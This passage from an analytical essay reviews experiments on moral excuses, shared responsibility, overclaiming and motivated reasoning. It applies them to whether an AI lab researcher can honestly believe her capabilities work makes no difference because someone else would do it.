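Falk and Szech also gave 110 people a way to make their own responsibility uncertain. Each person chose the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that their own assigned mouse would die. Every percentage point paid 20 cents, so certain death earned 20 euros. People who chose a probability between 0 and 100 per cent never found out what happened to the mouse.

Almost a third, 31.8 per cent, chose something in between, and 30.9 per cent spared the mouse for certain. In a separate group that could only kill or spare, 42.7 per cent turned down 20 euros to spare it. The middle options seem to have tempted some people who would otherwise have refused the money, though the difference between these groups is only weakly significant (p < 0.1).

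Falk and Szech use this experiment to suggest that people in moral conflict use uncertainty to protect their self-image. Those who chose odds between 0 and 100 per cent took 42 seconds to decide, compared with under 30 for the others. But a person who chooses 30 per cent instead of 100 also gives the mouse a real chance of survival. Someone who badly wanted the first six euros and cared less about the next fourteen could choose 30 per cent without deceiving themselves.

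Researchers can do something similar when they choose jobs. A researcher who is uneasy about training more capable models might move to building internal tools, which also help make models more capable, though their effect is less certain. The move could reduce the harm or only make it harder to see.

### Does a social norm stop the excuse?

A clear social norm against a selfish act may limit people's use of the replacement excuse. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports a series of experiments in which somebody else might step in if a person gave up a profitable but selfish act. In the 2017 working paper of the same name, people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the act, but where there was no norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise do so. The published version says only that the data are "consistent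 with the possibility" that norms have this effect, so it is safer to treat the finding as suggestive.

Ziegler and colleagues found a different result in their vaccine markets, where they varied how easily one trader could replace another. Each person could trade one unit in the first version and three in the second, and in both, anyone who held back reduced the total that the market could trade. In the third version, anyone could supply the whole market, so holding back achieved nothing if others were willing to trade. In the first version, 16 per cent of people tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and still cancelled a donation. The figure was 32 per cent in the second version and 83 per cent in the third.

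The traders knew that trading was frowned upon but did it anyway. They rated it as about equally inappropriate in all three versions, and most participants also rated taking one euro for themselves over a €1.50 donation as inappropriate. Markets made up only of people with middling moral concern did just as badly, so a few unscrupulous traders did not explain the result.

These findings are hard to reconcile. A norm may be weaker when people compete in real time, as the traders did, with fourteen seconds for each move and several rounds in which to watch others profit. Other experiments found no effect of sharing responsibility. The researcher Kajsa Hansson described them in an interview with the survey company Prolific. Groups of five voted on whether to take money, and people were no more selfish when voting in a group than when deciding alone. Those who thought their vote was less likely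 to be decisive were no more selfish than the rest.

AI labs hardly have a clear norm against capabilities work, since colleagues admire it and the company rewards it. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the replacement excuse should sway people more there than among those who think the work is shameful. If the vaccine markets are a better guide, a researcher could share her critics' disapproval of the work and still keep doing it, as long as she thinks she is easy to replace.

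### One sentence is enough

The experiments so far actually made people easier or harder to replace. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, changed only what people read. About 2,400 Germans made three choices, each between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between an 85-euro flight from Munich to Paris and a 110-euro train that took just as long. The experimenters picked a fifth of the participants at random and carried out one choice for each, either paying them the price difference or donating to a charity that would cut emissions by as much as the greener product would have.

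One group of participants got no further information. A second read neutral facts, for example that seats were still available and both journeys would go ahead. A third read the same facts plus a replacement excuse, which said that the flight would leave anyway and somebody else might take the seat. A fourth read a waste excuse instead, which said that the seat might stay empty.

The neutral facts alone had no significant effect on any choice. Compared with giving people no information, the replacement excuse raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points and the share choosing an ordinary T-shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though the second result is only weakly significant. It had no significant effect on whether people bought apples from New Zealand or Germany. The waste excuse had larger effects, with increases of 12.1 points for the flight, 11.5 for the T-shirt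 and 7.9 for the apples.

These results are preliminary. The group that read the replacement excuse contained more supporters of the AfD, a party that opposes climate policy, and fewer people with the school qualification needed for university. Danzer and Holzmann adjusted for both differences, but the effect was only five points, so even a small error could matter.

The participants' beliefs about one another are harder to explain. Danzer and Holzmann expected the waste excuse to make people think fewer others would fly, since it said the seat might stay empty. Instead, people who read it thought more would, by 6 percentage points. The experimenters suggest that participants may have adjusted their beliefs to make flying seem more acceptable. But the question was about other people in the same survey, and someone who had just read a persuasive reason to fly could sensibly expect them to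 find it persuasive too.

If reading a single sentence on a screen can change what people do, hearing it repeatedly from colleagues might have a larger effect. A researcher at a lab can also use the waste excuse, by saying that the company has already bought the chips and somebody may as well use them efficiently. No experiment has tested either sentence on AI researchers.

### From ten euros to a career

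The participants in Bonn gave up ten euros if they refused to let a mouse die, while a researcher who quits might give up a large salary, friends and the work she trained for. The bigger reward should make people more tempted to tell themselves that their choice makes no difference. It could also make that excuse unnecessary, because some researchers would keep such a job even if they believed the outcome depended on them, just as 46 per cent of people took ten euros when the mouse's life depended on them alone.

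Skill also matters, because it makes a researcher harder to replace. In the mouse experiment, any selfish participant could fully replace any other, and some of the vaccine traders could each supply the whole market. The typical engineer is in a fairly similar position, while a leading researcher is more like the traders whose absence left a gap. If the markets are any guide, leading researchers should be less persuaded by the excuse that someone else would do the work, though they also earn the most by staying.

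Researchers also make the same choice repeatedly over a career. The charity experiment suggests that people behave worse with experience when they share responsibility, but not when they act alone. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found otherwise when they repeated an experiment by Falk and Szech, in which people seemed more willing to kill mice when they traded in a market. Their extra treatments showed that repetition, not the market, made people more willing. If repetition alone makes people less scrupulous, a researcher who has stopped worrying after five years at a lab may simply have got used to the work, and the replacement excuse may have had little to do with it.

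Pay can tempt people into morally questionable work and also influence which people choose it. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Schneider, Brun and Weber in which morally questionable tasks came to pay more and people sorted themselves between the tasks accordingly. If AI labs work similarly, some of the high pay compensates staff for moral discomfort, and the people who feel the least discomfort find the offers most attractive. Competition for scarce skills could also explain the high salaries, so we can't tell from pay alone how much of this happens.

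Researchers at a lab have an advantage over the participants in Bonn because they can talk to each other for years. The participants sat in separate cubicles and were forbidden to speak. If the eight people in a group could have talked, they might have agreed to refuse. Each of them really would have been pivotal then, since one defector would have killed all the mice. Lab researchers can find out how many colleagues share their fears, and whether those colleagues would act if others did.

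## Does responsibility shrink even when nobody gains from it?

People who took the money in the mouse experiments had a motive to see themselves as blameless. Psychologists can remove that motive by asking people to judge strangers, or even machine parts.

### Ships and gears

Wu and Gerstenberg invented a village that builds ships. Each ship needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor, and the village may have several of each. Participants saw which three people had built a ship and how many others in each trade could have stepped in. They then rated how responsible each builder was for the ship, from 0 to 100.

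To predict the ratings, Wu and Gerstenberg developed what they call the counterfactual replacement model. Suppose the carpenter had been unable to help, and the village had asked the other carpenters one by one. If p is the chance that a particular substitute would have said yes, then 1 − p is the chance of a no. Multiplying the (1 − p) terms for all the substitutes gives the chance that every one of them would have said no, so

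replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The model predicts that the carpenter's responsibility falls as they become more replaceable. If each substitute has a 75 per cent chance of saying yes, the carpenter is 75 per cent replaceable with one substitute, 94 per cent with two and 98 per cent with three. Most of the drop in responsibility should therefore come with the first substitute.

The ratings from the first experiment's 100 participants followed this pattern closely. Half the participants judged gears instead of people. Each machine needed a blue, a green and a yellow gear, and the spares might be broken. Participants gave a gear less responsibility when it had more spares, much as the other half did with shipbuilders. Nobody has a motive to make excuses for a gear, so people must be able to discount a replaceable contribution without a motive to excuse it.

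The discount was far from total, though. The fitted model predicts a rating of about 88 out of 100 for a shipbuilder nobody could replace, and about 60 for one who would certainly have been replaced. For gears, the figures are 86 and 44. For 18 of the 50 people who judged shipbuilders, assuming that all three builders deserve equal credit predicted their ratings better than the simple model did. If Hanna thinks being replaceable leaves her with no responsibility, she is going much further than these observers did.

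A second experiment, with another 100 people, tested whether participants were just spreading responsibility over everyone in the picture. It made some substitutes busier than others. A builder with four mostly free substitutes got an average of 63 points, while one with four busy substitutes got nearly 70. The number of people was the same, so participants considered how likely the substitutes were to help. In a third experiment, Stanford students also saw how busy the actual builder had been. Spare builders and spare gears again lowered responsibility ratings.

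The outcomes in these experiments were all good, since every ship got built and every machine worked. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame for bad outcomes too, and they cite the mouse experiments in support, but participants in those experiments had money at stake. Also, no one in the village studies rated their own work. The studies show that replaceability affects people's judgements even when they have no stake, but that is only part of what an innocent explanation of Hanna's belief requires.

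### Three candidates for one job

A replaceable person usually makes less difference, so giving them less credit isn't a mistake in itself. But people can misjudge how replaceable someone is.

In Wu and Gerstenberg's example, if three substitutes each have a 75 per cent chance of stepping in, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. If each has only a 25 per cent chance, that figure falls to 58 per cent. But Wu and Gerstenberg write, drawing on earlier research, that people tend to think a replacement is only slightly more likely in the first case than in the second.

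Suppose three people outside Hanna's lab could do her job, each with a 25 per cent chance of accepting it and each 90 per cent as productive as she is. The lab then has a 58 per cent chance of replacing her, and 48 per cent of her work depends on her. If she treats all three as likely to accept, she will put the lab's chance at 98 per cent and her own contribution at 11 per cent. This arithmetic error makes her impact look about a quarter of its true size, and she would make the same error when judging a stranger's impact.

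She could also make the opposite mistake. Someone who sees little difference between the two cases may put both near 98 per cent, or both near 58. In experiments from the 1970s, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. They preferred a bet with a 50 per cent chance of winning to one with a 52 per cent chance, which paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was one-tenth red. Finding at least one substitute is the same kind of problem, so this error would make Hanna think she is harder to replace than she is. The third village experiment also gives little evidence that people overestimate small chances, since the model fitted the ratings of shipbuilders best when busy substitutes were given no chance of helping.

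People misjudge replaceability even when they have no motive to, but the evidence doesn't show that these mistakes usually make a person look more replaceable. Two other simplifications would have that effect more reliably.

One mistake is to assume that the candidates' answers are independent, as the formula does when it multiplies their chances of refusing. Suppose three candidates each have a 75 per cent chance of accepting, but all of them will refuse if a rival lab raises its pay and accept if it doesn't. The lab's chance of filling the post is then 75 per cent, not 98. In a hiring race, a single event often makes all the candidates unavailable.

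The other mistake is to ignore quality. In the village, any available carpenter builds an equally good ship. Wu and Gerstenberg acknowledge that in many real situations the quality of the replacement's work also matters. If Hanna considers only the 95 per cent chance that her lab would fill the post, her share in the earlier worked example falls from 14.5 per cent to 5 per cent.

How people frame the question may encourage this. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that people naturally imagine a replacement when somebody has to fill a particular role, as on a sports team, and otherwise imagine the same person acting differently. A job is a role, which may be why Hanna imagines someone else doing hers rather than herself doing safety research somewhere else.

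### Feeling less in control

Ratings of strangers don't measure how it feels to act oneself. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results the "sense of agency", and some have measured how it changes when other people are involved.

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, had people watch a balloon inflate. Players who stopped it with a button lost between 1 and 30 points, losing fewer the longer they waited. If it burst, they lost 80 to 99. In half the rounds, a second player, who was really a computer program, could also stop the balloon, in which case the first player lost nothing. After each round, people rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the number of points they lost.

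The analysis used only rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon. The other player did nothing in those rounds, so the participant's button had the same effect as it did when the participant played alone. Yet participants reported about half a point less control when the other player could have acted.

People also felt less in control when they lost more points, but the other player's presence reduced their sense of control by about the same amount whatever the size of the loss. If they had been using the other player as an excuse, we would expect this effect to be largest after a bad loss, when they had most to excuse. Beyer and colleagues conclude that participants were not strategically blaming the other player. They suggest that wondering what somebody else will do makes it harder to decide when to act, and that people then feel less in control of the result.

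This is decent evidence for an effect that doesn't depend on wanting to avoid blame, but the main analysis included only 20 people. Another 19 played outside the brain scanner, and the combined results were similar. A thousand points were worth one pound, so when somebody stopped the balloon, the largest possible loss was three pence. People may not bother to protect their self-image over three pence. The experiment shows that motives aren't necessary for the effect, but it can't show how people would feel about a loss that troubled them.

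The proposed explanation is also less certain than the effect. The precuneus, a brain region, was more active when another player was present, and also when people felt less control. But the link with control was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing four regions, and a further analysis found no evidence that precuneus activity explained why another player's presence reduced the sense of control.

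*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022) reports an experiment in which people really did share decisions. Forty participants chose between pairs of gambles, either alone, with one other player, or in a group of five. In pairs, the game used one of the two players' choices, and in groups, the majority decided. In some rounds, another player chose for them. Participants felt most responsible when they chose alone, less in a pair, less again in a group, and least when they had no choice.

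Much of this decline matched players' reduced influence over the result. In a pair, a player's choice counts half the time. In a group of five, one vote decides the result only if the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time if they vote at random. The table compares these chances with the average ratings, rescaled so that playing alone is 100 and having no choice is 0.

| | Chance that the player's choice decides (per cent) | Felt responsibility, rescaled |
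|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | 100 |
| In a pair | 50 | 61 |
| In a group of five | 37.5 | 49 |
| Another player chooses | 0 | 0 |

The rescaling sets the values in the top and bottom rows, so only the middle two are informative. In both, people felt slightly more responsible than their actual influence justified. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that being in a group makes people underrate their influence, although a feeling of responsibility is not the same as a probability.

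El Zein and colleagues also looked for self-serving bias, the tendency to take more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. They found a small bias when people played alone, in pairs and in groups. It was about the same size in all three cases, although the researchers had expected it to be stronger when people shared the decision. Self-serving bias therefore doesn't seem to explain why participants felt less responsible when they played with others.

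A more detailed analysis complicates this. Participants claimed more extra credit when a group adopted their choice and won than when they won alone. After losses, they disowned responsibility more when they had played alone than when a group had adopted their choice. Being in a group helped them claim credit rather than escape blame, the reverse of what the replacement excuse does. This may also have an innocent explanation, since learning that your side won the vote is a sensible reason to feel more responsible.

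The study had forty participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in bias between groups and individuals. The stakes were again small, since players expected a bonus of up to five pounds and a bad outcome only meant that they didn't add to it. Both experiments make it plausible that sharing a task is enough to lower how responsible people feel, but people with more to lose might still exaggerate the effect for their own comfort.

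Acting with others doesn't always lower the sense of agency either. Silver, Tatler and colleagues reviewed this research in *Social Agency as a continuum* (2020) and concluded that the degree of cooperation matters most. People tend to feel less agency when they barely cooperate with the person beside them, as with the balloon, and more when they cooperate closely. When they work towards a common goal, they may feel that "we" did it. A good research team is much more like this, so its members may feel responsible for more than they did themselves.

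According to Silver and colleagues, rank also matters in cooperative tasks with clear roles, where the person in charge can feel agency over what a subordinate does, while the subordinate feels less. A team leader could therefore feel more agency over a model than a junior engineer at the same lab who worked on it. But these studies mostly concern actions whose effects people see within seconds. Hanna may feel fully in control when she starts a training run and still believe that the lab would have run it without her.

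### Claiming too much

When the members of a team each estimate their share of the work, the shares usually add up to more than 100 per cent. If people generally underrated their part, the total would be less than 100. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) recounts that John Lennon said he had written 70 per cent of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", while Paul McCartney put his own share at 80 per cent.

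Psychologists call this overclaiming. Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly reported it in 1979 among married couples, who each rated their own share of household activities. The two partners' shares added up to only 103 per cent on average, but the couples also overclaimed for bad things, such as starting arguments and making a mess, which vanity can't easily explain. The usual explanation is that people notice and remember what they did themselves, good or bad, better than what their partner did.

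The same thing happens among researchers. *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) describes how group members often claim shares of the work that add up to more than is logically possible. When the researchers asked people who had co-written psychology articles to estimate their own share of the work, the totals averaged 140 per cent, according to Schroeder. These academics had careers to think about, so vanity may have played a larger part than it did for the couples.

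Schroeder, Caruso and Epley found in *Many hands make overlooked work* that overclaiming also grows with group size. Most of their data came from existing groups, but in one experiment they randomly assigned visitors to a Chicago museum to teams of three or six. The visitors squeezed a handgrip as often as they could in a minute, then estimated their share of the team's total. Their claims added up to 104 per cent in teams of three and 114 per cent in teams of six. In teams of six whose members rated only themselves, without first considering their teammates, the total was nearly 123 per cent.

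People lower their estimates of their own share as the team grows, but not by enough. On average, each person claims about 35 per cent in a team of three and 19 per cent in a team of six, when equal shares would be 33 and 17. Most people's self-respect doesn't depend on how well they squeeze a handgrip, so this too looks like an ordinary error, though people in a competition may still like to think they did well.

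A lab of 2,000 people is far larger than the groups in these experiments. An equal share of its work would be 0.05 per cent. If a survey allowed only whole percentages, Hanna would have to choose between zero and 1 per cent, which is twenty times too high. The trend in the experiments suggests that she would overclaim, but nobody has tested this in a group so large, and she might instead round her share down to zero.

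Results on blame are less consistent. In *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, Kruger and Gilovich (1999) asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide up responsibility for good and bad joint results and to guess how the others would divide it. They report that people have cynical expectations about how others assess responsibility. Summaries differ on what people actually claimed. According to a Colby College psychology website, people took more blame for bad outcomes than credit for good ones, while according to PsyBlog's *Naive Cynicism In Psychology*, the couples' claims came out about even. On either account, people were less self-serving than others expected.

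Hanna's critics may be making the same mistake as the darts players if they assume that her account of her own impact must be self-serving. But a darts player loses very little by admitting to a bad throw, while Hanna might find it much harder to admit that she shares responsibility for a possible catastrophe.

### Doing the work and making the difference

People can overclaim their share of the work and still underweight their own impact. The museum visitors estimated how much of the work they had done, while Hanna is estimating how much of the work would not have happened without her. She can believe both that she did most of a project to save memory and that the lab would have finished it without her.

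Ordinary attention could produce both beliefs, because she thinks about whatever comes to mind most easily. When asked what she contributed, she remembers her late nights and forgets her colleagues' work, so her contribution looks large. When asked what would happen if she left, she pictures the next engineer and forgets the vacancy, the slow start and the job that engineer left behind, so her contribution looks small.

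The errors can also partly cancel. Suppose Hanna believes she did twice as much of the lab's work as she did, and also forgets that her replacement would be less productive. The first error doubles her estimate of her impact, while the second cuts the fraction she thinks depends on her from 14.5 to 5 per cent. Her final estimate is about two-thirds of the correct figure, which is still too low, but closer than it would be if she had judged her share correctly.

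The overclaiming research is therefore strong evidence that people don't generally feel unimportant in a group. It provides little evidence about how replaceable people think they are, because the experimenters didn't ask what the team would have achieved with somebody else in their place.

### What a researcher can't see

Even someone with no stake and a good grasp of probability would find Hanna's impact hard to judge. The effects that matter are years away and spread over the whole world, and she will never see what would have happened without her.

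People learn to make good intuitive judgements when their surroundings are fairly regular and they find out soon whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed on roughly these conditions in 2009. Hanna's technical work often meets them. She changes some code, runs a test and learns within hours whether training got cheaper. She gets no such feedback on her beliefs about replaceability, and she may wrongly trust them as much as her technical judgement.

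Seeing what happens when colleagues leave tells her less than she might think. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a departure delays a project by two weeks on average, and that projects at the lab commonly finish six weeks early or late for other reasons. After a dozen departures, she could estimate the average delay only to within about three and a half weeks either way, even with perfect records and reliable estimates of how long the projects should have taken. Few researchers keep any such records. She could easily see no delay at all, or one of five weeks, and would need to watch about 36 departures to distinguish a two-week delay from chance variation. If she reports that nothing happens when people leave, she may be honestly describing what she saw.

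People also respond poorly to the size of an effect. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics objected that the questionnaire also described each number as about 2 per cent or less of the bird population, so people may have been responding to the percentages.

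That objection doesn't help Hanna much, because fractions can mislead people too. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students about clean-water aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. The students valued the aid more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Someone who responds to fractions may also feel that the 7,000 expected deaths in the worked example are negligible, because they are fewer than one in a million people alive.

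People in both studies had nothing to gain by ignoring the numbers. Insensitivity to scale can also make a researcher feel worse. If Hanna felt the same horror at any contribution to a catastrophe, she would feel as bad about one minute's acceleration as about a month's. This insensitivity makes her feelings a poor guide to the size of her impact, but it doesn't always make the impact seem too small.

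Her job also gives her a narrow view. She may know that her change cut the cost of one step in training by 3 per cent, but not whether the lab used the savings to train a bigger model, release the same model sooner or run more experiments. The managers who know the release schedule may not know which engineer's work changed it. Even an engineer who wants to think about harm may lack the information to assess it.

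Hanna can sensibly fill some of these gaps by asking colleagues, but she has to judge how much independent evidence their answers contain. Suppose each independent opinion that researchers are easy to replace should double her odds that they are. Ten such opinions would multiply the odds by about a thousand. If all ten colleagues got the idea from one manager's talk, their opinions together should only double the odds.

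People often miss this. In experiments by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, participants earned money for accurate estimates but tended to count the same information several times when it reached them through different sources. This mistake is easy to make in a lab, where people eat together, read the same internal documents and hear the same arguments. Colleagues who found those arguments unconvincing may have left, so Hanna wouldn't hear their objections at work.

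Relying on colleagues also makes ordinary error harder to distinguish from motivated reasoning. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, argue that motives and ordinary mental processes often work together to produce self-serving bias. This can also happen across several people. A senior colleague who badly wants to stay at the lab might persuade himself that nobody there makes a difference. If Hanna believes him because he is usually right, she has picked up a motivated belief without needing a motive of her own.

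## When does self-interest bend people's judgement?

A senior colleague who wants to stay at the lab may want to believe that nobody there makes a difference. On Kunda's account, he first has to build a case that would satisfy a neutral observer, and people often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments for them are strong. But his wishes can influence what material he finds for that case. In Kunda's example, people who hope to succeed academically may remember more of their successes than their failures, and invent theories about why their personalities suit academic life.

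Psychologists have disagreed about how wishes influence reasoning. In a theory by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, people with different wishes follow much the same train of thought but stop at different points. Kunda thought wishes can also lead people to call to mind different facts and rules from the start. Hanna could go wrong either way, by stopping at the comforting thought that someone else would fill her job or by remembering only the colleagues whose projects carried on without them.

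### A question with many defensible answers

People estimating their counterfactual impact have unusual freedom in this search. Suppose Hanna wants a small estimate. She can set r·s at 0.97, the top of the plausible range for a typical engineer, and account for the fact that progress also depends on computing power. Her year of work then brings advanced AI forward by about 4 minutes. If she wants a large estimate, perhaps because she is asking for a promotion, she can set r·s at 0.8, leave out computing power, and count the job that her replacement left behind, which gives about 95 minutes. An impartial economist might make any one of these choices, yet the results differ by a factor of 22. On the worked example's assumptions, they mean about 800 expected deaths or about 17,000, and Hanna can never check which is right.

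She also loses very little by being wrong. The economists Bénabou and Tirole argue that people trade off a belief's accuracy against its desirability, usually without realising it, and that the balance depends on what they stand to gain or lose. If Hanna makes a mistake in the training code, she has to fix it, but if she is wrong about her impact, nearly all of the harm falls on other people. Even at 38 minutes, her year of work raises her own chance of dying in a catastrophe by less than one in a million. But she might lose her job if she reached the correct answer.

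### Not wanting to know

A belief that suits somebody may still be true, so the most useful experiments keep the facts the same and change either what people stand to gain or how easily they can excuse themselves. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published a famous one in 2007. Participants could choose $6 for themselves and $1 for another person, or $5 each. Only 27 per cent took the $6.

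In a second version, there was a 50 per cent chance that the other person's two amounts had been swapped, in which case taking the $6 was best for both of them. Participants could click a button to find out for free. When the amounts had not been swapped, participants faced the same choice as in the first version, and this time 63 per cent of them took the $6.

Someone who doesn't click knows only that the other person is equally likely to get $1 or $5, whichever option they choose. Either option gives the other person $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar seems to harm nobody, and the participant's only questionable choice is not clicking the button.

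The comparison rested on just 35 people, but it has held up. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated it with 213 participants in Pittsburgh, who were dividing money with a children's hospital, and got 17 and 55 per cent. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found a smaller average effect. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid information about how their choices affected others than when they simply received it. Given the choice, 40 per cent avoided the information, even though it was easily available. Some of them may have been incurious or in a hurry, but the meta-analysis also found evidence that people avoid the information to protect their self-image.

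Like the participants, Hanna could find out more about the effects of her choice. She could ask the managers who plan releases what the lab did with her savings, or ask the recruiters how long a post like hers usually stays empty. If she never asks, she may be avoiding the answer, though she may also just be busy, and asking takes more effort than clicking a button. Ignorance also excuses her less than it excused the participants. Their choice was neutral on average if they didn't look, but Hanna already believes there is a ten per cent chance of catastrophe, so not knowing how much she adds to it doesn't make the expected harm zero.

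### A five per cent doubt

People can use doubt as an excuse even when they know all the relevant facts. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) studied 100 Stanford undergraduates. She first found the donation to the American Red Cross that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves, then introduced a risk that the charity would get nothing. A 5 per cent risk lowered the donation's value by 8 per cent when students weighed it against a certain donation, but by 32 per cent when they weighed it against money for themselves.

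A student who simply disliked taking risks with charity should have reacted the same way both times. Students also became more tolerant of risk to their own money when the alternative was a certain donation. Both shifts in their attitude to risk let them keep more.

"It probably wouldn't make a difference" is an excuse of the same kind, but Exley's finding applies to Hanna less well than it seems to. The students overreacted mainly to small risks that the donation wouldn't go through, whereas Hanna's resignation has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. The finding would apply better to a researcher who has noticed a flaw in a safety test and could almost certainly get it fixed by spending a weekend writing it up, but doesn't bother because there is a small chance that nobody will read the report.

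### Convenient beliefs about other people

The replacement excuse is a belief about what other people would do. *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people bend such beliefs. Two participants started with ten tokens each. One, the allocator, could move tokens between the two accounts. The partner could accept a side payment that cut the value of every token by two-thirds, and the allocator didn't know whether the partner had accepted it.

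Allocators were randomly assigned a limit of either two or eight tokens that they could move, and their partners didn't know which. An allocator's limit was therefore no evidence about whether the partner had taken the side payment. Yet allocators with the higher limit, who had more to gain from thinking badly of their partners, were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had taken it, even though they could win a prize for guessing correctly.

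Ahumada and colleagues repeated this experiment and Exley's as well as the one with the button. The table compares their results with the originals.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang: extra people taking the $6 when they could avoid knowing the harm | 36 points | 38 points |
| Exley: average fall in a risky donation's value when the person's own money was involved | 9.8 points | 4.7 points |
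| Di Tella and colleagues: extra allocators who thought their partner took the side payment | 32.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Di Tella and colleagues: rise in the estimated share of all partners who took it | 15.1 points | 3.0 points |

The third result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the fourth could easily have come from chance. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that allocators may distort only the belief they need to feel justified in taking tokens, which is their opinion of the partner they take from. If this is right, Hanna might be sure she is replaceable without having a particularly low opinion of how much AI researchers in general matter.

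But the result may not be reliable. In *Upset but (almost) correct*, Verrina (2023) ran a similar experiment with a larger sample and didn't find it. If anything, beliefs leaned the other way. Ahumada and colleagues report that another team, which kept the original instructions, did get results like the original ones. After comparing all these attempts, Verrina concludes that self-serving beliefs about others are "quite sensitive and hard to capture". This is a problem for explaining the replacement excuse by motivated reasoning, because of all these experiments, this one is the most like that excuse.

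Ahumada and colleagues also checked whether the same people used several kinds of excuse. Exley had found some connection in her sample, but they found none. People who acted selfishly without any excuse in one experiment tended to do so in another, but those who acted selfishly only with an excuse in one were no more likely than others to use an excuse in another. People may be willing to make only so many excuses in front of the same experimenter in an hour, which could explain the result. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that some people are excuse-makers by nature, or that Hanna must be honest with herself about her impact because she is honest with herself about other things.

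### When the commission comes first

Self-serving advice can come from greed or from self-deception. *Bribing the Self* (2020), by Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and two colleagues, separated the two by changing only when participants learned about a commission. Participants acted as advisers who compared two investments and recommended one to a client. Some learned which investment would earn them a commission before they compared the two, and others learned after comparing them but before making a recommendation. Those who learned first were more likely to recommend the investment that paid the commission. The timing would have made no difference if advisers had just wanted the money. Those who learned later had already formed an honest opinion, and apparently found it hard to ignore.

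Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2020), in *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?*, used a similar game with 8,923 advisers. Product A paid the client $2 with a probability of 60 per cent, so it was worth $1.20 on average. Product B paid $2 with a probability of either 80 or 40 per cent, with equal odds. Each adviser saw the result of one random draw from product B. A winning draw raised the chance that B was the better version to two-thirds, which made it worth $1.33 on average. A losing draw lowered the chance to a quarter and the value to $1.00. The draw therefore showed which product was worth more to the client on average, but an adviser who preferred the other product could tell himself that a single draw didn't mean much.

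Advisers who saw the clue before the commission gave more honest advice, but only when the two pointed to different products. If people just paid more attention to whatever they saw first, the order might also have mattered when both pointed to the same product, although advisers in that case had little reason to go wrong because their interests matched the client's.

Many advisers also had a strong preference about the order. When it cost them money to choose, 41 per cent paid to see the commission first and 30 per cent paid to see the clue first. Advisers got the order they wanted three times out of four. When they did, and there was a conflict of interest, those who had asked for the commission first recommended the product that paid it about 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked for the clue first. When advisers got the opposite order, the gap disappeared. The people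 who wanted an excuse gave better advice when they had to look at the evidence first, so they were not just more selfish by nature.

These choices are hard to reconcile with Kunda's claim that people don't notice when their wishes are influencing them. Some advisers seem to have paid for the chance to fool themselves, though others may only have been impatient to learn what they would earn. But outsiders also seemed to understand how the order would affect the advice. When the experimenters let them choose it for the advisers, those who would gain from good advice were more likely to make advisers see the clue first.

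People who take jobs at AI labs usually learn about the pay before they think about who else might have taken the post. Hanna already had an offer of a salary and shares when she first considered that question. Any bias the pay creates might persist after someone leaves the lab. In an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2016), advice stayed biased after the commission was removed. This weakens the defence that people like Geoffrey Hinton, who repeated the replacement excuse after leaving Google, had no salary there to protect, because they could have formed the belief while the money still mattered to them.

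### Mistakes that come and go

Self-interest can cause errors that look innocent. Most of the errors that might lead Hanna astray look innocent because people also make them when they have no stake in the answer, as with shipbuilders and gears. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) found that participants made mistakes in addition when a wrong total helped justify a selfish choice. These mistakes looked like poor arithmetic, but they disappeared when the experimenters removed the selfish motive.

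Exley and Kessler also studied two errors that psychologists usually attribute to ordinary cognition. One is correlation neglect, the double counting that could mislead Hanna when ten colleagues have all heard the same talk. The other is anchoring, where people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Selfish motives made both errors worse in some cases and milder in others.

This makes the two explanations of Hanna's belief harder to separate. People may make an error for ordinary reasons, but look for it and correct it only when it works against them. Suppose Hanna makes the innocent slip about three unlikely candidates that puts her contribution at 11 per cent instead of 48. If her manager used the same calculation to refuse her a pay rise, she might quickly find the mistake. Her wishes would then explain why she hadn't corrected the error, although they didn't cause it.

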